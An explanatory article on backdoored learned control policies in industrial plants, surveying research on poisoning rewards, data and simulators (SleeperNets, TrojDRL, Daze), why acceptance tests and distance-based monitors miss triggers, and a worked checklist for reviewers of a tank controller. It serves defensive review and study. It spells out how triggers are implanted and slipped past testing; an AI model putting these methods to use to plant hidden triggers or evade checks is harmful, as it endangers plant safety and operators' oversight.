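# Backdoored control policies: how hidden triggers get into learned controllers, and how to check for them

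## What a backdoored control policy is

A control policy is the function that turns measurements of a plant, such as temperatures, pressures and flows, into control actions, such as valve positions, pump speeds or switching commands. In most plants engineers write this function by hand. In a few, a computer learns it, usually as a neural network, which is a large mathematical function whose numerical weights are set by training and which a person can't interpret individually. A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that somebody has deliberately planted in such a network and that stays dormant until a trigger appears. The trigger can be a particular plant state, input pattern or sequence of events. Without the trigger, a backdoored policy runs the plant about as well as one with no backdoor. When the trigger appears, the policy outputs the target action, which is the action the attacker chose.

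An engineer who has to approve a learned controller usually relies on good trial runs as evidence of quality, but a backdoored controller performs just as well in them.

### How a controller learns

A feedback controller repeatedly measures the plant, compares the measurement with a target value, and acts on the difference. In a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by their boiling points, the controller reads the liquid level, moves a valve a little if the level is too high, then reads the level again and corrects. The standard hand-written method, proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, calculates each correction from the present error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing.

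Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, has its own terms for the same loop. The state is the set of measurements at one moment, and the action is whatever the controller sets in response. The reward is a number that scores each step, and the return is the sum of rewards over a run, usually with later rewards counting for less. A simulator is a program that computes the next state from the current state and action, so the learner can make its mistakes without affecting real equipment. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) applies these terms to the cooling plants of large buildings: the state is 50 sensor readings taken every five minutes, the action is a set of 12 equipment settings, and the reward is the negative of the energy used in those five minutes.

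A policy can learn in simulation, from logged data or from demonstrations. Yokogawa, a Japanese automation supplier, used simulation at an ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi. A column there produces butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, and operators had to set two of its valves by hand because the plant's automatic control could not manage them. Yokogawa built a model of the plant on a simulator and trained a policy on it with reinforcement learning. Operators first typed the policy's suggested valve settings into the control system themselves, and then the policy got direct control for 35 days in early 2022. ENEOS formally adopted it after about a year of trials, in which steam use fell by 40 per cent against manual control, by the supplier's own figure (Yokogawa, 2023). According to the customer account in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the policy is still in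 daily use, and operators can switch back to ordinary control at any time. Yokogawa (2025) has since announced several policies of the same kind at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where they control the removal of acid gases. According to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant*, those policies also trained on a plant simulator, and the plant kept its existing safety interlocks underneath them.

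Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on logged data, without the learner ever interacting with the plant. Luo and colleagues came close to this. They trained on records of how the buildings' existing controllers had run the cooling, about 10,000 examples a month, but once the policy was live they retrained it every day on all the data collected so far. In live tests at two sites, the policy used 9 and 13 per cent less energy than the rule-based controller. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) rightly counts this as two field experiments and not as a lasting rollout.

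In imitation learning, the learner copies recorded demonstrations of good control and needs no reward. If Yokogawa had recorded the Yokkaichi operators setting their two valves and trained a network to reproduce their choices, that would have been imitation learning.

### The two conditions

A backdoored policy must output the target action when the trigger is present, and without the trigger it must earn a return close to that of a clean policy, one trained in the same way without interference. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) writes both conditions as errors that the attacker wants to make small. Let s be an ordinary state, δ(s) the same state with the trigger in it, a⁺ the target action, π the clean policy and π⁺ the backdoored one.

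Where the policy picks from a list of discrete actions, such as which pump to start, the error in the triggered state is

1 − π⁺(a⁺ | δ(s)),

which is the probability that the policy does anything other than the target action. Where the action is continuous, such as a valve position between 0 and 100 per cent, hitting the target exactly is too much to ask, so the error is a distance:

E[ maxᵢ |aᵢ − a⁺ᵢ| ], with a drawn from π⁺(δ(s)).

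This is the expected size of the largest miss among the components of the action. If the target is one valve fully open and another fully shut, and the policy outputs 96 and 3 per cent, the error is 4 points. In both cases the attacker averages over states. The condition on normal behaviour is

E[ |V(π⁺, s) − V(π, s)| ],

where V(π, s) is the return that a policy collects from state s onward when nobody has altered anything.

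In theory, the two conditions need not conflict, so a backdoor need not reduce performance in a way that a careful buyer could spot. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) construct a form of tampering under which the best possible policy meets both conditions fully. Their proof assumes that triggered states never occur in normal operation, though they add that attacks can still work in practice if such states are merely rare during training.

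Experimenters report three quantities. The first, the attack success rate, is how often the attacker's intended result occurs when the trigger is present, but studies differ on what counts as a result. *TrojDRL* (2019), an early study on video games, reports the share of triggered states in which the policy takes the target action, alongside how often a clean policy takes that action anyway. If the target action is opening a valve and a clean policy already does so in 30 per cent of those states, a rate of 35 per cent shows little effect from the backdoor. Other experimenters count the share of whole runs that end where the attacker wanted. This measure is more relevant to a plant, since a single wrong valve command may have no visible effect on a slow process.

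Benign return is the reward a policy earns with no trigger present, compared with a clean policy's. Clean policies trained from different random starting points will score differently, so the fair comparison is with the spread of scores across several of them.

Poisoning means altering training data, rewards or simulated dynamics so that the learner picks up the behaviour the attacker wants. The poisoning rate is the share of training steps or samples altered. In SleeperNets it was below 0.05 per cent, on simulated tasks that included robot navigation, driving and stock trading. At 0.05 per cent, a month of the cooling data above would contain five altered records, which may or may not be enough to implant a backdoor. A run of ten million simulated steps would contain 5,000 altered ones, so the rate alone doesn't show how much data was altered.

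### What does not count as a backdoor

A backdoored policy has a fault inside it before anyone tampers with its input. A sensor attack, by contrast, can make a clean policy do damage. If an attacker makes a sensor report a false low temperature, the policy turns up the heat, as it should for a low temperature. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists sensor attacks, adversarial attacks (small, calculated changes to the input) and backdoors as separate threats to robots and other physical systems. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the paper that started the study of backdoors in neural networks, describes adversarial inputs as bugs in non-malicious models.

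A backdoor and a sensor attack can occur together, because an attacker may deliver a trigger through a hacked sensor. A useful way to tell them apart is to feed the same readings to a clean policy. The definition in *TrojDRL* similarly requires that a normally trained policy perform about the same with the trigger as without it. The distinction also affects which repair will work, because better-protected sensors stop false readings but not a backdoor whose trigger is a real plant state that the sensor reports correctly.

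Poisoning that makes a model worse in normal use is also a different problem from a backdoor. Gu and colleagues cite an earlier attack in which poisoning 10 per cent of the training data made a classifier misread one class 99 per cent of the time. They point out that a buyer would discover this by testing the model on a validation set, which is data held back for testing. The equivalent for a controller is a policy that holds the level badly on every shift, and ordinary commissioning ought to catch it.

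### Where an attacker could write

A learned controller passes through several hands before it reaches a plant, and each of these places accepts changes from somebody:

- **The simulator.** Whoever writes it decides which state follows each action. Common robotics simulators such as MuJoCo and PyBullet only take in actions and return states, while the customer's own code computes the reward. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues nevertheless planted backdoors through a simulator alone, without seeing the rewards.
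- **The reward code.** A small change here can pay the learner for the target action whenever the trigger is present, which is part of how *TrojDRL* worked.
- **The data store.** In a plant this is often the historian, the database of past measurements and control actions. Where a policy retrains every day on all past data, as in the cooling trials, one altered record feeds every later version.
- **The training machine.** An intruder on it, or a dishonest cloud provider, can alter states, rewards and stored runs.
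- **The finished weights.** A supplier or a download site can hand over a network that already contains the backdoor. Gu and colleagues even allow their attacker to set the weights by hand.

An attacker's options depend on when they can see the training data. Training proceeds in episodes, which are runs from a starting state to an end. Each episode produces a trajectory, the step-by-step list of states, actions and rewards. An attacker with inner-loop access alters the data as training generates them. At each step, the attacker sees the current state, decides whether to insert the trigger, sees which action the learner takes, and can then change what the environment returns, all without knowing how the episode will end. An attacker with outer-loop access waits until the episode finishes, reads the whole trajectory, and then chooses which steps to alter before the learning algorithm uses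 them.

Hindsight helps the attacker because a learner values an action by all the reward that follows it. A fixed bonus for the target action may be too small in a state where ignoring the trigger leads to large rewards later. An attacker with the complete trajectory can estimate those later rewards and adjust the bonus to account for them.

The distinction comes from SleeperNets, where Rathbun and colleagues argued that outer-loop access requires no more of an attacker than inner-loop access. This is true if the attacker has already broken into the training machine, as they assumed. Two years later, Rathbun and colleagues qualified the claim, noting that a malicious simulator gives only inner-loop access, while outer-loop attacks often need malware that can read the training machine's memory. Logged data are different because the records in a historian are already complete, so anyone who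 can edit them can see what happened later before changing a record, without access to the training machine.

### Why acceptance tests miss triggers

Gu and colleagues describe how a buyer normally accepts an outsourced model. The buyer measures the model's accuracy on data they held back and takes the model if the accuracy reaches a set level. A controller is tested the same way, with return in place of accuracy. A backdoored policy is designed to pass this test, so the test can expose it only if the trigger happens to appear.

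Suppose the trigger state occurs with probability p at each control step, and the test lasts n steps. One step misses it with probability 1 − p, all n steps miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of meeting it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a state occurs once in a million steps, a 10,000-step test has about a 1 per cent chance of reaching it. A policy that acts once a minute takes 525,600 steps in a year, which gives a chance of about 41 per cent. A 95 per cent chance requires about three million steps, or 5.7 years at that rate. If the Yokkaichi policy acted once a minute, its 35-day run had about a 5 per cent chance of reaching such a state.

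The formula assumes that the steps are independent, but in a real plant each minute's state depends on the one before. A column that is unusually hot at 14:00 will probably still be hot at 14:01. If the trigger state takes up the same millionth of the time but comes in hour-long spells, a year contains on average about 0.009 spells instead of 0.53 separate occurrences, and the chance of meeting one drops from 41 per cent to under 1 per cent. Seasons can lower the chance further, since a trigger tied to a hard frost will not turn up in a summer trial. A tester can raise the chance by deliberately steering the plant or the simulator into unusual states.

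None of this limits the attacker, who may be able to cause the trigger instead of waiting for it. Even if the trigger occurs during a test, people may not notice its effect. During the 35 days at Yokkaichi, operators called a manager several times to ask whether they could stop the policy, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. Nobody has suggested that anything was wrong with it. Learned controllers do surprising things even when they are working well, so testers could easily mistake a single odd command for normal behavior if the rest of the test looks fine.

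### Origins and the public record

Training a large network is expensive, so people pay others to do it or download a network that somebody else has trained. In 2017, Gu and colleagues showed that a dishonest trainer could return a network with a backdoor. They first trained a classifier of handwritten digits that made errors when a small mark appeared in the corner of the image. They then trained a classifier of American traffic signs that mistook a stop sign with a sticker on it for a speed limit sign. A yellow Post-it note was enough to trigger the error, and accuracy on unmarked images fell by less than 1 per cent. The backdoor partly survived when they retrained the network on Swedish signs, as a customer adapting a downloaded model might. With the trigger in the image, accuracy on the new task fell by 25 per cent on average.

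A classifier gives one answer per image, whereas a controller's action changes what it will measure next. In *Design of Intentional Backdoors in Sequential Models*, Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019) put a backdoor in a controller, a simulated agent that crosses a grid dotted with holes and can see only the squares around it. The user wants the agent to reach the top right corner, and the attacker wants it to reach the top left. The trigger was a patch visible for a single time step, and because the network had a memory, the agent kept heading for the attacker's corner after the patch had gone. On a 19-by-19 grid with 38 holes, over 1,000 trials without the trigger, the backdoored agent reached the user's corner 93.7 per cent of the time, against 95.2 per cent for a clean one. With the trigger, it reached the attacker's corner 92.3 per cent of the time. However, on an empty 23-by-23 grid, unlike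 the ones it had trained on, the agent went to the attacker's corner without the trigger, which Yang and colleagues call an unintentional trigger. *TrojDRL*, on Atari games, appeared in the same year, and both papers claim to be the first.

As of early October 2026 there appears to be no public report of a backdoored learned controller in an operating plant. The year's industrial incidents are of other kinds. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) covers the security firm Kaspersky's roundup of about forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter. The backdoors in that roundup are malware that lets an intruder into a computer network. The attacks behind a joint warning from US agencies this summer hit Siemens programmable logic controllers, the ordinary industrial computers that run pumps and valves, according to TechRadar's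 *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware*. Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* describes the closest physical demonstration, in which a laboratory team at Binghamton University planted a backdoor in the language model that plans a robot's tasks. When a request to cut an apple ended with a trigger word, the robot cut a plastic model hand instead.

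The closest real-world parallel contains no machine learning. Help Net Security describes fast16, a sabotage program uncovered by the security company SentinelLabs, with core components from 2005. It made engineering simulation software produce wrong results with no sign of a fault, but only under set conditions. One of its mechanisms worked only in simulations of explosion and compression at densities above 30 grams per cubic centimetre, which uranium or plutonium reaches when a weapon compresses it.

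The lack of reported cases is weak evidence of safety. Few plants run learned policies, and a backdoor causes no incident to report until its trigger occurs. According to Help Net Security, physical sabotage in general is rare because attackers seldom know which valve positions will wreck a given machine. This is less of an obstacle for someone who builds a plant's simulator or supplies its controller, because they already need much of that knowledge for their job.

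## Judging which triggers could occur in the plant

A backdoor does nothing until its trigger reaches the policy. A reviewer doesn't know what the trigger is, or whether there is one, but can work out which kinds someone could produce in this plant and which kinds the plant would block or distort before they reached the policy. The reviewer can then decide where to focus testing.

In this example, a learned policy sets the outlet valve of a storage tank that receives liquid from an upstream unit. Every ten seconds, the policy reads the level, inflow, outflow and liquid temperature. If the target action were to shut the valve, the tank would eventually overflow.

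Triggers for such a policy fall into four kinds. An added signal is one that normal operation wouldn't produce, such as a spike on the level reading. A rare combination is a set of individually ordinary values that seldom occur together, such as a high inflow with a low level and cold liquid. A pattern over time is a sequence, such as an inflow that rises and falls three times in an hour. The fourth kind is an action by another party, such as the upstream unit changing its output in a certain way. The kinds overlap, since the upstream unit can also produce a rare combination, but they involve different people and barriers.

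### Added signals

Somebody needs write access between the sensor and the policy to put a spike on the level reading. This could be an intruder on the control network, a technician working on the level transmitter, or the supplier of the software that prepares the readings. Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoors in DRL*, call this kind of trigger out-of-distribution and consider such access unrealistic for most systems. That may be too optimistic for a plant, because this summer's attacks on Siemens controllers hit the sort of computer that sensor readings usually pass through.

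Ordinary plant engineering already gets in this attacker's way. A filter that averages the last ten readings turns a single 20-centimetre spike into a 2-centimetre bump. If the tank has three level sensors and the policy receives the middle value, the attacker has to falsify two of them. The readings must also agree with each other physically, because the level can only change at the rate

dh/dt = (inflow − outflow) / A,

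where h is the level and A is the cross-section of the tank. With A at 10 square metres and an inflow that exceeds the outflow by 0.01 cubic metres a second, the level rises 6 centimetres a minute. A level reading that drops 20 centimetres in that minute contradicts the flow meters. None of these checks helps if the attacker can write to the policy's input after the checks have run, so the reviewer needs to know where in the chain each one sits.

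An attacker who gets a false level past the checks still doesn't control the inflow, the outflow or the temperature, and the policy's output can depend on all four. To see why this weakens a trigger, suppose the policy scores every action and takes the highest-scoring one. The trigger raises the target action's score by Δ, while the uncontrolled readings s give the ordinary action a lead of c(s). The backdoor works only where Δ > c(s), so the attack success rate is the probability that c(s) < Δ over the states in which the trigger appears. The attacker can raise Δ during training but can't control s when the trigger appears.

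Huang, Ye and colleagues tested this situation in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) on a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled research robot. Its policy steers it around obstacles to a goal using a camera and a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances in all directions. The attacker lays a small printed patch on the floor. The patch changes the camera image but not the lidar readings. Because those readings depend on the robot's position, the policy receives the same patch as part of a different overall input each time.

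Huang and colleagues trained the policies in a simulator at a poisoning rate of 5 per cent, then counted the real runs in which the robot carried out the target behaviour, such as turning right or driving straight at an obstacle. SleeperNets succeeded in 21.3 per cent of runs, TrojDRL in 34.5 per cent, and BadRL, which poisons only the training steps that influence learning most, in 57.0 per cent. The team's own attack succeeded in 83.5 per cent. On policies trained with a second learning algorithm, the attacks ranked in the same order, and the team's attack succeeded in 76.3 per cent of runs.

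The new attack uses a large family of patches instead of a single fixed one. An image-generating model produces them during training, so the policy learns to link the whole family to the target action. With one fixed patch, attack success fell to 43.4 per cent. When there was no patch on the floor, the backdoored robot reached its goal in 89.1 per cent of runs, compared with 91.1 per cent for a clean policy. Tripling the poisoning rate raised attack success to 89.4 per cent but cut success without the patch to 81.6 per cent, a drop that a careful acceptance test might catch.

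It is unclear how much of the older attacks' weakness came from the lidar. Every policy in the experiment used both camera and lidar, so there is no camera-only robot to compare with, and a real camera brings its own variation in light and angle. When Huang and colleagues stopped simulating that variation in training, their own attack fell to 56.7 per cent. They describe an attacker who can only alter training data, but their attack also requires control of the training code, because their training procedure includes an extra step that pushes the policy directly towards the target action.

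For the tank, uncontrolled measurements such as the inflow are a partial barrier, and only if the policy uses them. If changing the inflow reading hardly changes the valve command, that reading provides no protection.

### Rare combinations of normal values

An in-distribution trigger is made of values that can also occur in normal operation. If somebody fills the tank with cold liquid at a high rate while the level is low, the readings pass the filter, the redundant sensors agree, and the level changes as the flows require. None of the checks in the previous section would detect such a trigger, because they only test for false readings.

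In *Stop-and-Go*, an early demonstration in traffic control, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) simulated 21 vehicles on a circular road 230 metres long. Human drivers on such a road fall into waves of stopping and starting without any outside cause, and one automated car with a learned policy can smooth the waves out. The policy's inputs are the speeds and positions of its own car and the car ahead. The attacker retrains the policy on ordinary data mixed with samples that pair a certain combination of the two speeds and the gap with the target action, and then supplies it. The clean policy needed 80,000 samples, and 800 were enough to describe the trigger. Later, the attacker drives the car ahead and adjusts its speed until the combination occurs, without tampering with any sensor.

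One version of the attack causes a crash so that the attacker can claim on the other side's insurance. The automated car was travelling at about 4 metres a second, roughly 2 metres behind a car travelling at 2.2 metres a second. The backdoored policy accelerated and hit the car ahead within a second, while the clean policy braked hard. The attack worked in all 20 simulations, each started from different random conditions. In the other version, the policy brakes and then accelerates at the wrong moments, and the traffic waves come back. Without the trigger, the backdoored policy earned an average return of 468.2, compared with 469.2 for the clean policy.

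Wang and colleagues chose their triggers in two steps, and a reviewer can repeat both. They first required physical plausibility: a speed that vehicles on this road can reach, and a gap no shorter than the car in front. They then measured how far the trigger lay from ordinary data with the Mahalanobis distance,

D = √[(x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m)],

where x is the candidate state, m is the average of the normal data, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how widely each measurement spreads and how the measurements move together. The crash trigger lay at 8.8 and the congestion trigger at 15.48. Both were inside the boundary of 26.98 that enclosed 99 per cent of the ordinary data, so a monitor with that boundary would have let them through.

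The published distances are probably squared. The squared distances of a data set from its own average must average out to the number of variables measured, which is only a handful here, and that is impossible if 1 per cent of the points lie beyond an unsquared distance of 26.98. A plant monitor that compared unsquared distances with the published threshold would therefore apply a far looser test than intended. The measure also assumes that normal data form a single cloud. If a tank is usually either nearly full or nearly empty, its data form two clouds with the average between them, so a half-full state that almost never occurs would get a distance close to zero.

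The study simulated identically programmed drivers on one small ring, so it doesn't show how hard such triggers are to implant in general. Ashcraft and colleagues tried four simulated tasks, three of them with in-distribution triggers. The out-of-distribution trigger is in LavaWorld, a grid with hazard squares to avoid, where the attacker adds a constant to every input value or multiplies every value by a constant. Randomized LavaWorld scatters ten hazard squares at random, and the trigger is five of them forming a cross. In Colorful Memory, the agent has to remember an object and find its match, and the trigger is a pattern of wall colours. In Modified Safety Gymnasium, a simulated three-wheeled car must reach a green circle and avoid a red one, and the trigger is two drifting blocks moving into set positions around the car.

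| Task | Success with the trigger, in selected policies | Poisoned training runs in which the backdoor took hold | Clean training runs that learned the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | 98% | 242 of 450 | 415 of 450 |
| Randomized LavaWorld | 93% | 99 of 741 | 496 of 496 |
| Colorful Memory | 100% | 242 of 360 | 90 of 180 |
| Modified Safety Gymnasium | 98% | 239 of 240 | 240 of 240 |

The success figures for the first three tasks cover only policies that the team picked because they had learned both behaviours well. The counts of training runs for the two lava tasks also include triggers other than the ones described above. Policies learned the backdoor in 13 per cent of runs in Randomized LavaWorld and in nearly all runs in Modified Safety Gymnasium. Even a 13 per cent rate is a concern when the attacker is the supplier, who can train eight policies and ship the one that worked. Somebody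 who tampers with a customer's own simulator may get only one attempt. The team also poisoned two of every ten parallel environments in the grid tasks, enough that somebody checking the training data would have a fair chance of noticing.

Attackers who build a trigger from ordinary values, rather than an added signal, also risk it occurring by accident. In Colorful Memory, a trigger of three wall squares in six possible colours has 216 patterns, so a test of 1,000 random episodes has a 99 per cent chance of showing it. A trigger of nine squares has about ten million patterns, too many for an ordinary test to cover. However, the backdoored agents often misbehaved on patterns that merely resembled the trigger. For a nine-square trigger, 45 patterns differ from it in one square, and an agent that also reacts to those will misbehave about once in 219,000 episodes instead of once in ten million.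 Ashcraft and colleagues reduced this problem by also training the agents to behave normally on near misses. An attacker who skips that step makes the backdoor easier to find by testing, so a reviewer should estimate how often the plant comes close to a suspicious state, as well as how often it reaches that exact state.

### Patterns over time

A policy can react to a sequence only if it has a record of the past, either in a memory inside the network, as in Yang and colleagues' grid agent, or in past readings among its inputs. The reviewer can check the policy's design for both. If the tank policy has no memory and reads only present values, it can react to the current inflow but not to the fact that the inflow has risen and fallen three times. BADControl, an attack on the data that engineers use to tune feedback controllers, uses an oscillation as its trigger.

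The tank damps fast swings in the inflow before they reach the level reading, though the inflow reading shows them in full. If the inflow swings by q cubic metres a second either side of its average, at an angular frequency ω and with the outflow constant, the level swings by q/(Aω). In the 10-square-metre tank, a swing of 0.01 cubic metres a second that repeats every minute moves the level by about 1 centimetre. The same swing repeated every hour moves it by 57 centimetres. A fast, large oscillation in the level reading therefore has to come from the sensor or the network, while a slow one could come from the upstream unit.

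A trigger can also have memory when the policy has none. *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (Wei, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies this case in Markov decision processes, where the probability P(s′ | s, a) of the next state s′ depends only on the present state s and the action a. The attacker watches the plant through incomplete observations and keeps a finite memory. Each observation o updates the memory from q to δ(q, o), and the new memory state sets the probabilities of leaving the plant's dynamics unchanged or switching to one of several altered versions.

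So this trigger falsifies no measurement. It changes how the plant responds to an action, and Wei and colleagues give the example of putting a motor slightly out of step. For the tank it might be an outlet valve that somebody has made sluggish. They call a backdoor stealthy if it meets two conditions. The first limits the disturbance at every time t:

|Pₜ(s′ | s, a) − P₀(s′ | s, a)| ≤ d for all s, a and s′,

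where P₀ describes the undisturbed plant and d is small. An operator with limited data then has trouble telling the disturbed plant from the normal one. The second condition gets the policy through acceptance:

V₀(π⁺) ≥ (1 − ε) V₀*,

where V₀(π⁺) is the backdoored policy's return in the undisturbed plant, V₀* is the best return any policy could earn there, and ε is small. The attacker looks for the policy and the trigger together, choosing the pair that does most for the attacker's own reward within both limits. A simulator of the plant is enough for this, without the equations behind it.

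They tested the method on a six-by-six grid where a robot collects rewards and avoids traps. Normally each move slips to either side with probability 0.1. The trigger could change that probability to 0 or 0.3, and the attacker saw the robot's position 80 per cent of the time. With ε at 0.2, the backdoored policy earned 13.49 without the trigger and 1.27 with it.

Neither condition was strict in this experiment. Wei and colleagues give d as 0.2, the change in the chance of slipping to each side, but raising both chances to 0.3 cuts the chance of the intended move from 0.8 to 0.4. A monitor that knew both sets of probabilities would need about a dozen moves, on average, to favour the disturbed plant by 100 to 1. The second condition let the policy give up a fifth of the best possible return, which a buyer seldom knows. With ε at zero, the policy had to match the best possible return, and the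 disturbance still cut its return to 7.67. Much of the damage is therefore ordinary sensitivity to a plant that behaves worse than expected, which a robustness test would find even if no one suspected a backdoor. The policy's design accounts for the further fall to 1.27.

Sometimes a trigger looks normal at each moment but is implausible as a sequence. Blocks drift freely in Modified Safety Gymnasium, so two of them may well end up on either side of the car. But it is close to impossible for both to keep pace with the car at fixed angles for a whole run by chance. The policies in that experiment received only one moment at a time and still reacted to the trigger, but anyone looking through the recorded positions would see the pattern.

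### Another party's actions

In many plants, the easiest person to overlook is someone authorized to act. For example, the operator of the upstream unit can change the tank's inflow without touching the tank, its sensors or its network.

Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021), in *BACKDOORL*, planted backdoors that an opponent triggers through its own behaviour, in this case by standing still for a few steps. They used four simulated contests between walking robots, including a race, a blocking game and sumo wrestling. They first trained a policy to lose as quickly as possible, then trained a network with memory to copy normal play until the trigger and the losing policy afterwards. The policy had to lose quickly because the network's memory of the trigger fades.

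With the trigger, the victim's win rate fell by 17 to 37 percentage points, depending on the contest. The largest fall, from 47.1 to 9.9 per cent, came in a race between two-legged robots. The victim's loss rate in that race also fell, from 52.2 to 20.8 per cent, because most races ended in a tie. The clean agents in the comparison faced normal opponents, so the figures don't show how a clean agent would perform against an opponent that stands still. In the race between four-legged robots, the victim won 40.9 per cent of games with a trigger of 5 steps and 5.0 per cent with one of 100 steps, but a longer trigger is also more likely to be noticed. Retraining the victims on 1,000 normal games raised their win rates against the trigger by 7 to 15 points in three of the four contests and lowered the win rate in the fourth.

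Both robots in these contests could see each other the whole time, which parties in a plant usually can't. In *Action-Perturbation Backdoor Attacks on Partially Observable Multiagent Systems*, Chen, Qiu and Zhang (2026) study agents that observe only part of their surroundings, so an adversary can't be sure when its actions will show up in another agent's observations, or how strongly. Their method scores each possible trigger action by its influence on what the other agents observe, and uses the scores to train an adversary that sets off the backdoors with few actions. They report that the adversary does this efficiently in their experiments.

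The same uncertainty protects the tank to some extent. A buffer vessel between the two units smooths changes in flow made by the upstream operator, and a limit on how fast the inflow may change rules out abrupt patterns. Neither safeguard prevents a slow change to an unusual but permitted flow.

### Filling in the table

The access column should list people and firms by name, including those with a legitimate role. The barrier column should list only barriers that exist today and do not depend on the control policy.

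The reviewer can use the plant's historian to estimate how often the trigger state occurs naturally, counting separate spells in or near the state, not single readings. If a year of records contains no spell, the true rate could still be as high as about three a year, since a rate of three gives a 5 per cent chance of a year without any. Ten years without a spell lower that limit to about one every three years, provided the plant hasn't changed in that time.

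Filled in for the tank, the table might look like this:

| Trigger type | Access needed | Natural frequency | Existing barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added signal: a spike or offset on the level reading | Write access between sensor and policy, or hands on the transmitter | Only through sensor faults; count them in the maintenance log | Filter, middle value of three sensors, check against the flows; partly, the readings the attacker doesn't control |
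| Rare combination: high inflow, low level, cold liquid | Influence over the upstream unit, or none if the attacker is content to wait | Count spells in the historian, near misses included | No sensor check helps; an independent high-level switch that stops the inflow limits the damage |
| Pattern over time: inflow rising and falling on a set rhythm | Control of the inflow for the length of the pattern | Search the historian at several rhythms | None needed if the policy has no memory and reads no past values; otherwise the filter, for fast patterns only |
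| Altered plant response: a sluggish outlet valve | Physical or network access to the valve or its drive | Wear produces it too; see the valve's service history | Comparison of the commanded valve position with the measured position and outflow |
| Another party's actions: the upstream unit steps its output up and down | Normal authority over the upstream unit | Ask that unit's operators and check their logs | Buffer vessel, limit on the rate of change of inflow |

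## Checking a simulator or digital twin

A tampered simulator alone can train a policy to react to a trigger. Attacks on simulated dynamics go back some years. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes several in which the attacker changes how the environment responds to actions in order to steer what the learner does. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun and colleagues made such a change depend on a trigger. Their attack, Daze, assumes an attacker who writes the simulator but can neither read nor change the rewards.

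### How Daze works

Suppose the tank policy trains in a supplier's simulator, and the supplier wants the policy to shut the outlet valve whenever a certain mark appears in the readings. The simulator works correctly at nearly every step, but occasionally, at random, it adds the mark to the readings it returns. What happens next depends on the policy's command.

If the policy shuts the valve, the simulator ignores the command and returns the same readings without the mark, and the policy chooses again. If the policy does anything else, the simulator discards that command and moves the valve at random for several steps. This "dazed" period lasts longer the further the command was from the target, and the readings carry a different mark until it ends.

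The customer's own reward code scores all of this correctly. Random valve movements get low rewards, so the policy learns to avoid them by commanding the valve to shut when it sees the mark. This command doesn't lower the reward in training because the simulator never carries it out, but the real plant will.

The method works only if random actions are worse than chosen ones. Let Q(s, a) be the return that a policy can expect if it takes action a in state s and then carries on as usual. The best action is always at least as good as the average one:

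maxₐ Q(s, a) ≥ averageₐ Q(s, a),

with equality only where every action is equally good. Rathbun and colleagues assume that acting at random is never part of an optimal policy. Formally, for any policy that does no better than random choice in some state, there is another that beats random choice everywhere and earns more from every state.

That assumption is safe for a walking robot, which falls over if its joints move at random, but less safe for a slow plant. If the tank receives 0.01 cubic metres a second and its valve can pass up to 0.02, a minute of random valve positions would typically move the level by about 1.4 centimetres. If the reward code penalises only a level outside a band two metres wide, the policy loses no reward by ignoring the trigger in most states. Rathbun and colleagues argue that the attack should still work as long as the policy can reach some states where random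 actions do harm. Nobody appears to have tried it on a slow industrial process.

Under their assumption, they prove two theorems:

1. A policy that is optimal in the tampered simulator takes the target action in every triggered state.
2. A policy that is optimal in the tampered simulator is also optimal in the honest one, in every normal state.

This is because a policy that always obeys the trigger never enters a dazed spell, so the tampered simulator behaves the same as the untampered one under that policy. Both theorems describe the best possible policy, which real training only approaches. Like the SleeperNets proof, they assume that triggered states don't occur in normal operation, so they don't cover in-distribution triggers.

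### What the experiments found

Rathbun and colleagues tested Daze on three MuJoCo tasks, four Atari games and two robot tasks of their own. In the MuJoCo tasks, simulated bodies learn to run, hop or reach for a point. The poisoning rate was 1 per cent for the MuJoCo and robot tasks and 0.3 per cent for Atari. For comparison, the researchers also ran TrojDRL and SleeperNets, which tamper with rewards. All figures below come from simulation and are averages of five training runs.

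| Task | Daze success | TrojDRL success | SleeperNets success | Benign return, Daze | Return, clean policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah (MuJoCo) | 92.4% | 20.3% | 3.3% | 1,627.8 | 1,736.3 |
| Hopper (MuJoCo) | 94.1% | 25.6% | 7.5% | 2,321.5 | 2,085.4 |
| Reacher (MuJoCo) | 98.5% | 65.5% | 0.0% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Intersection (robot) | 92.3% | 65.5% | 99.8% | 226.7 | 238.4 |
| Waiter (robot) | 93.2% | 5.4% | 74.5% | 392.7 | 441.3 |
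| Q*bert (Atari) | 99.3% | 88.2% | 100% | 18,052 | 17,322 |
| Frogger (Atari) | 99.9% | 95.7% | 100% | 479.8 | 380.4 |
| Pacman (Atari) | 99.4% | 98.6% | 100% | 591.8 | 628.7 |
| Breakout (Atari) | 97.6% | 98.5% | 100% | 465.6 | 476.5 |

The MuJoCo comparison overstates Daze's advantage over the reward attacks, because those attacks were built for discrete actions and the team had to write its own versions for continuous ones. On the Atari games, where the original versions apply, SleeperNets did slightly better than Daze.

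The MuJoCo trigger was also artificial. The team appended a number to the state solely to signal a triggered or dazed step. No real plant has such an input, and a reviewer could find it by counting the policy's inputs. A policy can probably learn to react to a dedicated signal more easily than to a pattern in ordinary readings, so the rates of 92.4 to 98.5 per cent are likely higher than they would be on a plant. On Atari the trigger was a small checkerboard in the corner of the screen.

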